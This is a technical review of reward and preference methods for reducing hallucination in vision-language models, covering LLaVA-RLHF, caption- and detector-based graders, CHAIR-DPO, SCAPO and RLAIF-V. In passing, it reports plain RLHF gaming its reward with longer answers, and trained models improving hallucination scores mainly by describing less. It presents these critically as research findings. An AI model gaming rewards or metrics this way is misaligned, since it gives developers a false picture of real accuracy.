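Most of the gain on LLaVA-Bench came from enlarging the reward model from 7B to 13B, which added 5.6 points. Fact-RLHF added another 0.7. The larger reward model also received higher-resolution images (336 by 336 pixels) than the 7B model it was grading (256 by 256). The MMHal-Bench score did not improve with the larger reward model and rose only with Fact-RLHF.

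The last row adds the captions and rationales, the correctness bonus and the length rule all at once, and Sun and colleagues didn't train a model with only the captions or only the rules. The comparison therefore shows that the whole package scored higher than plain RLHF, but not whether the captions helped the reward model catch more hallucinations. Sun and colleagues attribute plain RLHF's poor result on MMHal-Bench to the model gaming the reward by writing longer answers, which a length penalty could have fixed without captions.

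The LLaVA-RLHF paper does not report how often the reward model agreed with the worker's choice with and without captions. Testing this directly on a held-out portion of the 10,000 comparisons would have taken little extra work.

Sun and colleagues ran one preliminary test that used the reward model without reinforcement learning. They used it to discard the lowest-scoring 30%, 50% or 70% of LLaVA's training data, then trained on the rest. LLaVA-Bench scores were 81.8, 81.5 and 81.2, compared with 81.0 for the unfiltered data, and results on MMHal-Bench barely changed. They suggest that the reward model may have been too weak, or that the model being trained needed to see bad answers as well as good ones. The gains may also have been small because GPT-4 wrote this training data from captions, so its answers would seldom contradict them. The test therefore gives little evidence about how well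 captions expose the errors of a model that looks at images.

### Higher scores without fewer hallucinations

MMHal-Bench has 96 questions, one for each combination of eight question types and twelve topics. The types include counting, spatial relations and questions about objects that aren't in the picture, such as whether the jam on a plain slice of toast is strawberry. Sun and colleagues chose questions about photographs from the OpenImages dataset on which the original 13B LLaVA hallucinated.

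GPT-4 grades the answers. The version available at the time accepted only text, so it received the names of the objects in the photograph and a human-written answer instead of the image. Its judgments matched people's 94% of the time on whether answers from two tested models contained hallucinations.

GPT-4 gives 3 to 6 points to an answer without hallucinations and 0 to 2 points to an answer with them. Within each range, more informative answers get more points. An average can therefore rise without any drop in the number of answers that contain hallucinations, and this is what happened after Fact-RLHF:

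| Model | MMHal-Bench score | Response-level hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 7B | 1.55 | 76% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 7B | 1.76 | 67% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 7B | 2.05 | 68% |
| LLaVA 13B | 1.11 | 84% |
| LLaVA-SFT+ 13B | 2.43 | 55% |
| LLaVA-RLHF 13B | 2.53 | 57% |

The hallucination rate fell when Sun and colleagues added human-annotated data to supervised fine-tuning, although the 13B LLaVA was bound to do badly on questions chosen to make it fail. After Fact-RLHF, the rate rose by one percentage point for the smaller model and two for the larger, or one or two answers out of 96. The higher scores must therefore have come almost entirely from more informative answers. This doesn't fit the paper's conclusion that Fact-RLHF "effectively minimizes hallucinated outputs".

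On a more generous reading, plain RLHF may have made hallucinations more common, and Fact-RLHF may have prevented that increase. The paper gives plain RLHF's score on MMHal-Bench but not its hallucination rate, so the published figures neither support this reading nor rule it out.

One of the paper's own examples shows the problem. Sun and colleagues present LLaVA-RLHF's answer about the Houston photograph, which named George Bush Intercontinental, as an example of greater helpfulness. The answer includes the claim that a large sign gives the airport's name, a detail their reference doesn't contain. LLaVA-SFT+ answered only that the photograph was taken at the Houston airport. LLaVA-RLHF did give the better answer about the motorcycle, where LLaVA-SFT+ said that the rider was a man.

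### A later measurement

Yu and colleagues later compared the 13B LLaVA-RLHF with many other models. In one of their tests, MHumanEval, people check 146 answers, 96 to the MMHal-Bench questions and 50 to requests for detailed descriptions. They found at least one hallucination in 72.6% of LLaVA-RLHF's answers, compared with 67.1% for LLaVA 1.5 7B, which was not trained on preferences.

This doesn't prove that Fact-RLHF made the model worse. LLaVA 1.5 is a different model, about half the size, with different training data. The right comparison would be LLaVA-SFT+ 13B, the same model before reinforcement learning, but Yu and colleagues didn't test it. The test is also stricter than MMHal-Bench in one respect, since a single error in a long description makes the whole answer count as hallucinated.

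LLaVA-RLHF did better on Object HalBench, which measures how often descriptions mention common objects that aren't in the image. It hallucinated in 38.1% of descriptions, compared with 54.5% for LLaVA 1.5 7B. Captions should help most with this kind of error, because captioners usually name the main objects. A heavy penalty on long descriptions should also help.

The results on MMHal-Bench itself are harder to reconcile. Sun and colleagues reported a score of 2.53 and a hallucination rate of 57% for LLaVA-RLHF 13B. Yu and colleagues reported 2.02 and 62.5% for a model of the same name and size on the same 96 questions. Yu and colleagues don't explain the difference, which may come from a different version of GPT-4 or different settings when the model wrote its answers. The half-point gap between the two papers is larger than the 0.3 points that separate Fact-RLHF from plain RLHF in the ablation,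 so a gain that small on 96 questions is weak evidence that Fact-RLHF is better.

### A mug that no caption mentions

Suppose a photograph shows a cat asleep on a laptop, with a mug at the edge of the desk, and five people write captions that mention only the cat and the laptop. A model that includes the mug in its description is correct, but nothing in the captions confirms it. If the mug weren't there, the captions might be identical, and the same description would contain a hallucination.

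How much a missing mention should count against an object depends on how likely a captioner would have been to mention it. Let $p$ be the probability that the object is really there, judged before reading the captions, and let $q$ be the probability that at least one caption mentions it if it is there. If captioners never mention things that are absent, then

$$P(\text{there} \mid \text{no mention}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)}$$

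Suppose the reward model is 80% sure of both the cat and the mug after looking at the image. Captioners would almost always mention a cat on a laptop, say 99% of the time. If none of them did, the probability that there is a cat would drop from 80% to 4%. They would mention a mug at the edge of the desk perhaps 10% of the time, so the missing mention lowers its probability only from 80% to 78%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why captions are good evidence about the main subject of a photograph, which the reward model is most likely to recognize without help, and very weak evidence about small things in the background, which it recognizes least reliably.

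A good reward model would learn this difference. The workers saw the images, so they should often have preferred answers with true details that the captions left out, and the reward model can also check the image. Sun and colleagues didn't test it on such details, so we don't know whether it learned the difference from 10,000 comparisons. If it penalized every uncaptioned object, training would teach the model to leave out true details, which lowers coverage. But it wouldn't penalize an invented mug if it completely ignored whether the captions mentioned an object.

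LLaVA-RLHF's results on POPE, a test that asks whether particular objects are in an image, show a slight sign of excess caution. After Fact-RLHF, the 7B model's share of "yes" answers fell from 47.1% to 41.8%, and its F1 score, which combines finding the objects that are there with not claiming ones that aren't, fell from 82.7 to 81.5. Both figures also fell for the 13B model. Marking down objects that the captions don't mention would produce this pattern, but the correctness bonus for yes-or-no questions might too, and no experiment separates the two effects.

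The problem is worse for a grader that can't see the image at all, such as the GPT-4 judge in MMHal-Bench. Its instructions include an example in which a human describes a dog under a yellow umbrella on a beach, with a rope, some people and a clear sky, and the model's answer puts the dog near the water. The instructions call this a hallucination, saying there is no water in the image, although neither the human's description nor the list of objects mentions water. Whoever wrote the example could presumably see the photograph, but GPT-4 can't, so the example encourages it to treat a missing mention as proof of absence. This conflicts with a later instruction to be cautious because the human-written answer may not cover everything.

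Longer references reduce the problem, because a thorough description is more likely to mention the mug. For a test called RefoMB, Yu and colleagues gave the model judge a carefully written description of each image, and its verdicts agreed with people's 96% of the time. But RefoMB covers only 120 images, and writing equally thorough descriptions for the tens of thousands used in reinforcement learning would cost far more than collecting five short captions per image.

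### Captions written by a model

The finished LLaVA-RLHF model doesn't read captions, so a user can show it any photograph. During training, however, the reward model needs factual text for every image it scores answers about. COCO and A-OKVQA already included that text. Screenshots, receipts and medical scans rarely come with five captions, as COCO images do, and a general caption such as "a crumpled receipt on a table" wouldn't help the reward model check the total.

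The COCO captions were also unusually well suited to the questions. GPT-4 had written LLaVA's conversations from captions and object boxes, so it tended to ask about things the captions described. Ordinary users don't base their questions on captions, so captions would probably answer fewer of them.

One way around the shortage is to let a model write the captions. Zhang, Gui and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization of Video Large Multimodal Models from Language Model Reward*, did this for video with a model called LLaVA-Hound. They took ten evenly spaced frames from each of 900,000 videos and had GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts images, write a detailed caption from them. The rest of the grading needed only text:

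1. ChatGPT read 80,000 of the captions and wrote three questions with reference answers for each.
2. LLaVA-Hound watched the videos and wrote six answers to each of 20,000 questions.
3. ChatGPT compared each answer with the caption and the reference answer, explained its assessment and gave a score from 1 to 5.
4. For each question, an answer with a score of 3 or more and an answer with a lower score formed a preference pair. Questions without both kinds of answer dropped out.

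This produced about 17,000 pairs for DPO. Zhang and colleagues estimate that grading cost under $20, at $1.50 per million tokens, compared with the $3,000 that Sun's group paid for 10,000 human comparisons. The $20 figure looks too low. It would buy about 13 million tokens, or 111 for each of the 120,000 answers, and each answer's share would have to cover the instructions, a detailed caption and ChatGPT's explanation. Even at ten times the estimate, grading would be cheap. Captioning 900,000 videos with GPT-4V is a separate and much larger expense, although the captions were also used to train the model.

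To check whether captions could replace the video, Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4V grade some of the same answers while looking at the frames. Excluding ties, GPT-4V and ChatGPT, which graded from the captions, agreed on the better answer in just over 70% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The correlation between their scores was 0.47, which is modest, especially since ChatGPT already preferred one answer in each pair. The check also compares one model with another, and GPT-4V had written the captions. If it misread the frames the same way both times, both graders would make the same mistake.

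The training did raise average accuracy, from 62.7% to 70.8%, on three existing video tests whose questions don't come from GPT-4V's captions. The three versions of ChatGPT used as judges gave quite different scores, but the gain was between 7 and 10 points with each. These tests expect one-word answers, so they show that the model gives better short answers, but they reveal little about hallucinations in longer ones.

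Zhang and colleagues built a second test for longer answers. Accuracy rose from 66.1% to 75.5% on videos from the same sources as the training data. This result is less independent because GPT-4V wrote the captions for the test, ChatGPT wrote the questions and reference answers from those captions, and the version of ChatGPT that had graded the training answers also graded the test.

Suppose a video shows a woman pouring oil into a pan, but GPT-4V's caption describes the oil as water. ChatGPT then generates a question about what she is pouring, with "water" as the reference answer. LLaVA-Hound answers "oil" in one attempt and "water" in another. ChatGPT scores both answers using the caption and gives "water" the higher score, so DPO trains the model to prefer the wrong answer. If a test caption contained the same mistake, the model would gain a point for repeating it.

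## Object detectors as checkers, and models that learn to say less

Five people can caption a photograph of a desk without mentioning the mug, but an object detector can still search the image for one. Older detectors recognize a fixed list of objects, while open-vocabulary detectors take any noun as text and return a box around each match they find. Detectors don't need human-written captions, so they can check descriptions of photographs that have none.

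*ViGoR* (2024) was an early method that used a detector in the reward. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used two detectors to build preference pairs for DPO. Its method, SENTINEL, needs no human labels or large proprietary model.

### Checking one sentence at a time

Peng and colleagues had models describe 300 COCO photographs and looked at where hallucinated objects appeared. Later parts of the descriptions mentioned fewer real objects and more hallucinated ones. When the researchers replaced a second sentence that contained a hallucinated object with one that didn't, the sentences after it contained fewer hallucinated objects. One hallucinated object seems to make the next more likely, so their method checks each sentence before the model writes another.

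They first tried this without any training. LLaVA-1.5-7B wrote five candidates for each sentence, a detector checked them, and the description continued from a candidate without false objects. The response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 52.7% to 33.5%, but writing so many candidates made every description slow. SENTINEL does the checking during training instead:

1. The model looks at an image and writes several candidates for the next sentence, stopping each at the full stop.
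2. A parser turns each candidate into triplets. "A little black cat sits on a chair next to a table" gives (cat, is, little), (cat, is, black), (cat, sit on, chair) and (chair, next to, table). SENTINEL keeps the nouns that name physical things, here the cat, the chair and the table.
3. Two open-vocabulary detectors, Grounding DINO and YOLO-World, look for each object in the image.
4. An object counts as present if both detectors find it and as hallucinated if neither does. If they disagree, it is uncertain and SENTINEL ignores it. One hallucinated object makes the whole sentence hallucinated, while a clean sentence contains only objects that both detectors found.
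5. A clean sentence and a hallucinated one form a preference pair. SENTINEL then adds the clean sentence to the description and returns to the first step, until the description is finished.
6. The model trains on the pairs with DPO.

The DPO loss here compares two sentences instead of two whole answers. Both sentences follow the same text, so the model learns only from the point where they start to differ. Peng and colleagues also prefer clean sentences that mention at least one object already in the description, because they found these better preserve the model's general abilities.

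The second step discards much of a sentence's meaning. It reduces (cat, is, black) to "cat", so the sentence would pass the check even if the cat in the image were white. A sentence would also pass if it described two cats where there is one, or placed the cat under the table when it is on the chair. Detectors can sometimes count objects, but SENTINEL checks only whether they are present. Other methods add tools to check text and outside facts.

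### Large gains on objects

Peng and colleagues made 8,600 pairs for the 7B version of LLaVA-1.5 and 7,000 for the 13B version, from about 4,000 photographs. They tested the models on Object HalBench, on AMBER, which has 1,004 images with hand-made lists of objects, and on several tests of general ability:

| Test | 7B before | 7B after | 13B before | 13B after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench, response-level hallucination rate | 52.7% | 4.3% | 46.0% | 3.3% |
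| Object HalBench, false share of objects mentioned | 28.0% | 2.6% | 23.0% | 1.9% |
| AMBER, response-level hallucination rate | 35.5% | 14.6% | 31.9% | 11.7% |
| TextVQA, reading text in images (higher is better) | 58.2 | 58.2 | 61.2 | 61.0 |
| MM-Vet, general ability (higher is better) | 31.0 | 32.6 | 36.0 | 36.2 |

The improvement on Object HalBench is very large, but SENTINEL's lead over TPO, the best earlier method in the comparison, amounts to only about four of the benchmark's 300 descriptions. TPO reached 5.6% with the 7B model. SENTINEL also helped newer models that hallucinated less to begin with, lowering Qwen2.5-VL-7B's rate from 15.0% to 4.7%.

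AMBER also includes yes-or-no questions about different kinds of error. The 7B model's F1 score rose by 6.3 points on whether objects exist, 4.9 on their number, 3.6 on their attributes and 2.9 on relations between them. The largest gain was on existence, the only one of these that the detectors check. The other gains are harder to explain, since a sentence with the wrong colour or count could easily have been the preferred one.

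The ablations show which parts of the procedure matter, again for the 7B model on Object HalBench:

| Version of SENTINEL | Response-level hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Full method | 4.3% |
| GPT-4 rewrites both sentences in another style | 4.8% |
| Pairs come only from the first hallucination in a description | 5.3% |
| Uncertain objects count as hallucinated | 8.3% |
| The description continues from the model's ordinary next sentence | 8.6% |
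| Pairs of whole descriptions instead of sentences | 10.1% |
| Uncertain objects count as present | 10.3% |
| The description continues from a hallucinated sentence | 14.3% |

Differences of a point or less amount to three descriptions at most, so the rewriting result means little. The larger differences are more convincing, and suggest that keeping false objects out of the text the model continues from matters a good deal, as does leaving out objects on which the detectors disagree.

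Detector-made pairs are easy to produce, but each one improves the model less than a human correction does. With 2,000 pairs, SENTINEL only lowered the hallucination rate to 39.0%, while RLHF-V, an earlier method trained on human corrections, lowered it to 12.2% with 1,400 examples. SENTINEL achieved a lower rate than RLHF-V when it used about six times as many examples as RLHF-V had.

### How much a detector's silence proves

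If a detector doesn't report an object, the object may be absent or the detector may have missed it, just as a caption may leave out an object that is present. How often each happens depends on the detector's recall (the share of present objects it finds) and on how often the objects the model mentions are actually in the image.

The following numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that a model mentions 1,000 objects, of which 800 are really in the images. A detector finds 90% of the objects that are present and falsely reports 5% of those that are absent. It will be silent about 80 true objects and 190 false ones, so an object that it doesn't report is absent in 190 of 270 cases, or about 70%. In general, if $t$ is the share of mentions that are true, $r$ the detector's recall and $f$ its rate of false reports, then

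$$P(\text{absent} \mid \text{silent}) = \frac{(1-t)(1-f)}{(1-t)(1-f) + t(1-r)}$$

| Detectors | True objects missed | False objects not reported | Chance that an unreported object is absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One with 90% recall | 80 | 190 | 70% |
| One with 60% recall | 320 | 190 | 37% |
| Two independent, each with 90% recall | 8 | 180.5 | 96% |

With 60% recall, which is plausible for small or half-hidden objects, most of the objects that a grader would mark as hallucinated are really there. The detector is much more reliable when it reports that an object is present. With 90% recall, it reports 720 objects that are there and 10 that aren't, so about 99% of its detections are correct.

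Flagging an object as invented only when neither detector finds it removes most of the false flags if the detectors' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful. A fork behind a glass is hard for any detector to find, and detectors trained on similar photographs tend to miss the same unusual objects. If the second detector misses half of the objects the first one misses, instead of a tenth, the 96% in the table falls to 82%.

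In a separate comparison, Peng and colleagues found that two detectors worked better than one. The trained model's hallucination rate was 14.3% with Grounding DINO alone, 12.3% with YOLO-World alone and 6.6% with both. The second detector therefore adds information, but the comparison doesn't show how often both detectors miss the same object. Counting those shared misses on a few hundred hand-labelled images would settle the question.

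In the illustration, the two detectors would disagree about 163 objects, of which 144, or 88%, are really there. Even so, SENTINEL did slightly worse when it treated such uncertain objects as present than when it treated them as hallucinated (10.3% against 8.3%). One reason may be that some false objects then enter the description and lead to more. Another may be that real detectors report absent objects more than 5% of the time. Peng and colleagues noticed that a third detector, OmDet, often reported absent objects, and the model trained with it hallucinated in 19.3% of descriptions.

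A detector that misses objects also penalizes detailed sentences more than sparse ones, even when both are true. With one detector at 90% recall, a true sentence that names one object has a 10% chance of being marked as hallucinated. The chance rises to 27% with three objects and 41% with five. Two independent detectors would reduce the five-object figure to 5%.

### A perfect score for three objects

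The most common measure of false objects is CHAIR, which researchers devised in 2018 to score image captions:

$$\text{CHAIR} = \frac{\text{false objects mentioned}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}$$

Repeated mentions count each time, so a caption that mentions the same invented bench twice has two errors.

Suppose a photograph contains ten objects. One caption names eight of them and adds two that aren't there, which gives it a CHAIR of 20%. Another names only three of the ten and gets a perfect 0%. Many people would find the first more useful despite its errors, but a grader that uses CHAIR alone will always choose the second.

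Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) built a grader of this kind in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*. Their method, CHAIR-DPO, samples two answers to the same question and runs one detector, DETR, on the image to find objects from the COCO dataset's classes. CHAIR-DPO treats the detected objects as the complete list of those objects in the image, matches words in the answers to the list with a table of synonyms, and marks the answer with the lower CHAIR score as preferred. DPO then trains the model on the pairs.

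An object therefore counts as false if even one detector fails to find it. If DETR misses a fork, an answer that mentions the fork gets a worse score and may rank below one that leaves it out.

Compagnoni and colleagues also discard every pair in which both answers have the same CHAIR score, which removes nearly 90% of the data and leaves about 70,000 pairs for LLaVA-1.5-7B. Discarding ties is sensible if the only aim is to reduce errors, but it also removes every pair in which neither answer contains a false object. If one of those answers names eight true objects and the other names only three, the model is never trained to prefer the first.

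The results on AMBER show the cost. Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model:

| Model | CHAIR | Response-level hallucination rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 7.6% | 35.0% | 51.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.5$ | 3.8% | 18.4% | 48.7% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.3$ | 3.2% | 16.2% | 47.4% |
| CHAIR-DPO, $\beta = 0.2$ | 3.0% | 14.7% | 46.6% |

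As the model gained more freedom to follow the reward, it mentioned fewer false objects but also described less of the image. Two other methods in the same comparison had different results. REVERSE reached a hallucination rate of 10.2%, but its coverage fell to 26.9%. MFPO lowered the hallucination rate to 22.5% and raised coverage to 55.7%, so a model can improve on both at once.

Peng and colleagues report AMBER's hallucination scores for SENTINEL but not its coverage score. They had GPT-4o-mini rate how detailed the descriptions were, and the 7B model's average rose from 8.21 to 8.32 out of 10. But the rating prompt contains only the description, so a model could score well by saying more about fewer things. One of their examples suggests this can happen. LLaVA-1.5 describes a bathroom with a sink, a bathtub, a shower, a mirror, several bottles, a toothbrush and a cup. SENTINEL's version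 mentions two sinks and a mirror, returns to the mirror twice, and leaves out the shower, which GPT-4V also identified in the photograph.

### Long captions with fewer things in them

In *Say Less, Hallucinate Less?*, Lee (2026) measured how much of the improvement from preference training a model could get just by stopping earlier. Lee studied four public preference-trained models built from LLaVA-1.5-7B: CHAIR-DPO, RLAIF-V (which splits answers into claims), CSR and HA-DPO. The study did not include SENTINEL.

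A language model ends its answer by producing a special end token. Lee added a constant to that token's score at every step, which makes the untrained model stop sooner. Larger constants produce shorter captions that name fewer objects. Varying the constant gives a curve of hallucination against coverage, and each trained model can be compared with the point on the curve with the same coverage.

On 500 COCO images, the untrained model had a CHAIR of 14.4% and CHAIR-DPO had 3.9%, a gain of 10.5 points. But CHAIR-DPO's coverage was also lower, at 65.1% instead of 80.5%. When the untrained model stopped early enough to have the same coverage, its CHAIR was about 6.3%. Stopping early therefore reproduced 77% of the gain without any training. Lee repeated the comparison on a second set of 500 images:

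| Model | CHAIR | Coverage | Words per caption | Kinds of object per caption | Gain reproduced by stopping early (first set, second set) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 14.4% | 80.5% | 90 | 3.2 | – |
| RLAIF-V | 3.4% | 68.4% | 93 | 2.2 | 61%, 58% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 3.9% | 65.1% | 78 | 2.1 | 77%, 61% |
| CSR | 5.5% | 66.0% | 75 | 2.2 | 86%, 74% |
| HA-DPO | 12.1% | 76.2% | 84 | 2.8 | Too uncertain to say |

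This fits the earlier finding that false objects are more common towards the end of a description. Cutting off the end removes many of them, along with some true ones.

The trained models don't write much less, though. RLAIF-V's captions are slightly longer than the untrained model's but name about one fewer kind of object. When Lee matched the models by number of words instead of coverage, stopping early reproduced at most 24% of the gain. A developer who checked only caption length would have missed the problem.

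Making the trained models write more didn't help much either. When Lee reversed the constant so that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR wrote longer captions, they recovered only 2% to 9% of the coverage they had lost on COCO. Between 94% and 96% of the added object mentions repeated things the caption had already named. RLAIF-V, for instance, extended a caption about a wedding cake with a sentence about the couple enjoying a lovely moment.

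Some of the improvement remained at equal coverage, where RLAIF-V's CHAIR was 4.3 to 5.0 points better than the untrained model's and CHAIR-DPO's was 2.4 to 4.6 points better. The share due to stopping early also varies with the test. On AMBER, it was only 20% for RLAIF-V, which lost little coverage there, and 64% for CHAIR-DPO. But when Lee combined errors and coverage into one F1 score on COCO, none of the four models was clearly better than the one it started from.

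Lee also tested what CHAIR-DPO had learned by measuring how much training changed the probability of each object word in the untrained model's captions. CHAIR-DPO had lowered the probability of false objects more than that of true ones, as it should, but the difference was just as large when Lee replaced the photograph with an unrelated one. The model seems to have learned which words are often wrong in captions, not how to check them against a particular image. RLAIF-V did much better on this test, and most of its preference for true objects disappeared with the wrong photograph.

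It is hard to predict how SENTINEL would do. Its pairs compare one sentence with another, so they never directly reward the model for stopping. But its preferred sentences return to an object the description has already mentioned, which could encourage the repetition that Lee found in other models.

### Putting the missing objects back

The untrained model's caption names about half of the objects that RLAIF-V, CHAIR-DPO and CSR leave out on COCO. Lee therefore proposes running both models and combining their captions. If the untrained model mentions an object that the trained model doesn't, and assigned the word a high enough probability, the method adds a sentence to the trained model's caption saying that the object is also in the image, without checking whether it is.

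On the second set of COCO images, this restored nearly all of the lost coverage but also brought back most of the errors. The false share below counts each kind of object once per caption, so it is higher than CHAIR:

| Captions | Coverage | False share of distinct objects |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 80.1% | 26.9% |
| CHAIR-DPO | 64.6% | 7.6% |
| CHAIR-DPO with objects restored | 79.5% | 25.0% |

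Only 41% of the objects added to CHAIR-DPO's captions were in the images. The combined captions are barely better than the untrained model's, and no better than those the untrained model produces when it stops slightly early to match their coverage. RLAIF-V did better, with a false share of 21.6% after restoration. Adding back about half as much coverage also gave a better balance for both models. The study's diagnosis is convincing, but its remedy is weak for CHAIR-DPO.

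Lee notes that the added objects need checking, and a detector would be well suited to the job because only its positive reports matter here. In CHAIR-DPO's case, about 39% of the objects that only the untrained model mentioned were true. If the method added only those found by the detector from the illustration, with 90% recall and 5% false reports, about 92% of the additions would be true. It would add roughly 230 true objects and 20 false ones across the 500 images, compared with about 234 true and 331 false for Lee's method. Nobody appears to have tried this, and real results would probably be worse, since objects that a trained model leaves out are likely to be harder than average to detect.

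### Paying for true objects

Another remedy is to reward the model for mentioning objects that are in the image. *Beyond Saying Less* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) identifies two obstacles. First, ordinary labels cover few objects, so a grader can't confirm most of the true things a model mentions. Second, methods such as GRPO give every token in an answer the same credit, so a few false objects can also make the model less likely to mention the real ones around them.

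To deal with the first obstacle, Long and colleagues built a dataset called DOPA. They collected the objects that their model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, tends to mention and reduced them to 160 labels with 894 alternative names. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, then labelled each of the 160 objects as present or absent in each of 5,000 COCO photographs. This removes an ambiguity in ordinary label lists, where a missing object may be absent or just unlabelled. With DOPA, they could check 5.13 objects per answer sampled from their model, compared with 2.73 using COCO's own labels.

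Their training method, SCAPO, handles the second obstacle by splitting each answer into subsentences, which are roughly clauses, and rewarding each one separately:

$$r = \begin{cases} -r_h\,\lambda_h(n_{\text{false}}) & \text{if it mentions any false object} \\ -r_{\text{reg}} & \text{if it mentions no object} \\ r_g\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{new}}) + r_{\text{rep}}\,\lambda_g(n_{\text{rep}}) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

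Here $n_{\text{false}}$ is the number of false objects in the subsentence, $n_{\text{new}}$ the number of true objects not mentioned earlier in the answer, and $n_{\text{rep}}$ the number of true objects it repeats. The constants $r_h$, $r_{\text{reg}}$, $r_g$ and $r_{\text{rep}}$ set the size of each reward or penalty, and the functions $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_g$ grow with the counts. Repeating a true object earns only a small reward, and a clause about the pleasant atmosphere, for example, loses points.

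Suppose the caption with eight true and two false objects has five clauses with two objects each. If both false objects are in the same clause, training discourages that clause and encourages the other four. If they are in different clauses, training discourages both clauses, including the true object in each. This is still far more precise than one score for the whole caption. The caption with three true objects is rewarded for those three, but gets no reward for mentioning no others.

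Long and colleagues trained the same model with SCAPO twice, once with COCO's labels and once with DOPA's. For the first two rows they labelled separate COCO test images in the same way as DOPA:

| Measure | Before training | SCAPO with COCO labels | SCAPO with DOPA labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO images with dense labels, CHAIR | 11.8% | 11.6% | 9.4% |
| COCO images with dense labels, coverage | 50.5% | 52.0% | 69.6% |
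| AMBER, CHAIR | 4.9% | 4.6% | 4.8% |
| AMBER, coverage | 64.0% | 66.1% | 73.2% |
| MMHal-Bench, response-level hallucination rate | 39.6% | 34.4% | 33.3% |

The denser labels clearly raised coverage, by 19 points on the COCO images and 9 on AMBER, which has its own labels. Stopping early can't explain these results, because it would have lowered coverage. The effect on errors is much smaller. CHAIR hardly moved on AMBER, and since it measures the share of mentioned objects that aren't in the image, a model that mentions more objects at the same CHAIR makes slightly more errors per answer. SCAPO mostly taught the model to describe more without becoming less accurate.

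To see what the reward for each clause contributes, Long and colleagues also trained with a single score for the whole answer. When the score counted only errors, CHAIR fell to 4% and coverage dropped sharply. When it combined errors and coverage, coverage rose, but CHAIR also rose, to 17%. Training was unstable when it rewarded single objects instead of clauses, and both CHAIR and coverage increased. Standard GRPO, trained on the same DOPA labels, also produced descriptions with fewer facts. A model judge that splits descriptions into separate facts counted an average of 41.6 in the untrained model's detailed descriptions and 31.7 after GRPO. SCAPO kept about as many as the untrained model.

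These results depend on the labels, which come from a model that can also misread images. Long and colleagues checked a random 30 images for each of the 160 labels, improved the instructions where they found mistakes, and repeated this until a fresh sample of 30 had none. A label that is wrong 5% of the time would still pass this check about one time in five. The check is weakest for rare objects. DOPA marks 76 of its labels as present in fewer than 100 of the 5,000 images, so a random 30 would usually include at most one image with the object. If the labeler overlooked half of the forks, the error could easily go unnoticed, and SCAPO would then penalize the model being trained for mentioning forks that are really there.

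## Splitting an answer into yes-or-no questions: RLAIF-V

With DOPA's 160 labels, a grader can check whether a photograph contains a fork, but not whether the fork is bent or what time the clock above the table shows. No list drawn up in advance can cover everything a model might write. RLAIF-V, which Yu and colleagues released in May 2024 and presented at the CVPR conference in 2025, takes its questions from the answer being graded. A language model splits the answer into claims, and a labeler model looks at the image and answers yes or no to each one.

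Yu and colleagues wanted to train on grades from open models, without human labels or paid access to a model such as GPT-4V. Open models at the time were poor at grading whole answers. Answering a single question about the clock is much easier than grading a paragraph, which requires a labeler to find the false statements, weigh them and choose a number.

### One answer, five claims

The method has seven steps:

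1. The model in training writes several answers to the same question about an image. The settings stay the same and only the random seed changes.
2. A small language model extracts the facts from each answer, rewrites them as sentences that make sense by themselves, and leaves out opinions.
3. It turns each fact into a question. "The clock reads around 11:20" becomes "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
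4. The labeler receives the image and the question. Its probabilities of answering "yes" and "no" are $p_{\text{yes}}$ and $p_{\text{no}}$.
5. A claim counts as rejected if $p_{\text{no}}$ is higher than $p_{\text{yes}}$. The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims.
6. Two answers with different scores can form a preference pair. Yu and colleagues keep at most two random pairs per question, and discard pairs with a very short preferred answer until preferred and rejected answers differ in length by less than one word on average.
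7. The model trains on the pairs with DPO. The improved model then writes new answers, and the process starts again.

For an answer $y$ with claims $c_1,\dots,c_m$, the score is

$$S(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbf{1}\big[p_{\text{no}}(c_i) > p_{\text{yes}}(c_i)\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a photograph shows a woman in a red coat on a station platform, with one suitcase, under a clock that reads 10:55. The model writes that a woman in a red coat is standing on the platform with two suitcases, that the clock reads around 11:20, that a dog is sitting at her feet, and that the scene feels lonely. The remark about loneliness is an opinion, so five claims remain. The probabilities here are invented:

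| Question | Yes | No | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a woman on the platform? | 0.97 | 0.02 | Accepted |
| Is the woman wearing a red coat? | 0.91 | 0.07 | Accepted |
| Does the woman have two suitcases? | 0.38 | 0.57 | Rejected |
| Does the clock read around 11:20? | 0.50 | 0.45 | Accepted |
| Is there a dog at the woman's feet? | 0.06 | 0.92 | Rejected |

This answer scores −2. Another answer from the same model mentions the woman, the coat, one suitcase, a bench and the same wrong time. The labeler accepts all five claims, so this second answer scores 0 and becomes the preferred one. The two answers differ mainly in the dog and the second suitcase, so DPO mostly makes those less likely. It doesn't correct the time on the clock, because both answers contain the same error and the labeler accepted it. The score also doesn't reflect how close each decision was, so the doubtful claim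 about the clock counts the same as the obvious one about the woman.

Having one model write both answers greatly reduced hallucination. Yu and colleagues tested this with questions from RLHF-V, the earlier dataset of human corrections. LLaVA 1.5 7B hallucinated in 28.5% of Object HalBench descriptions after training on the original human data, and in 10.1% after training on pairs of its own answers. When they replaced the preferred answers with the human-corrected ones, the rate was 25.7%, although the human text was more accurate. They suspect that the model learned superficial differences in style instead of accuracy. None of the answers in RLHF-V came from LLaVA 1.5 7B, so many of the corrected errors may also have been ones it seldom made.

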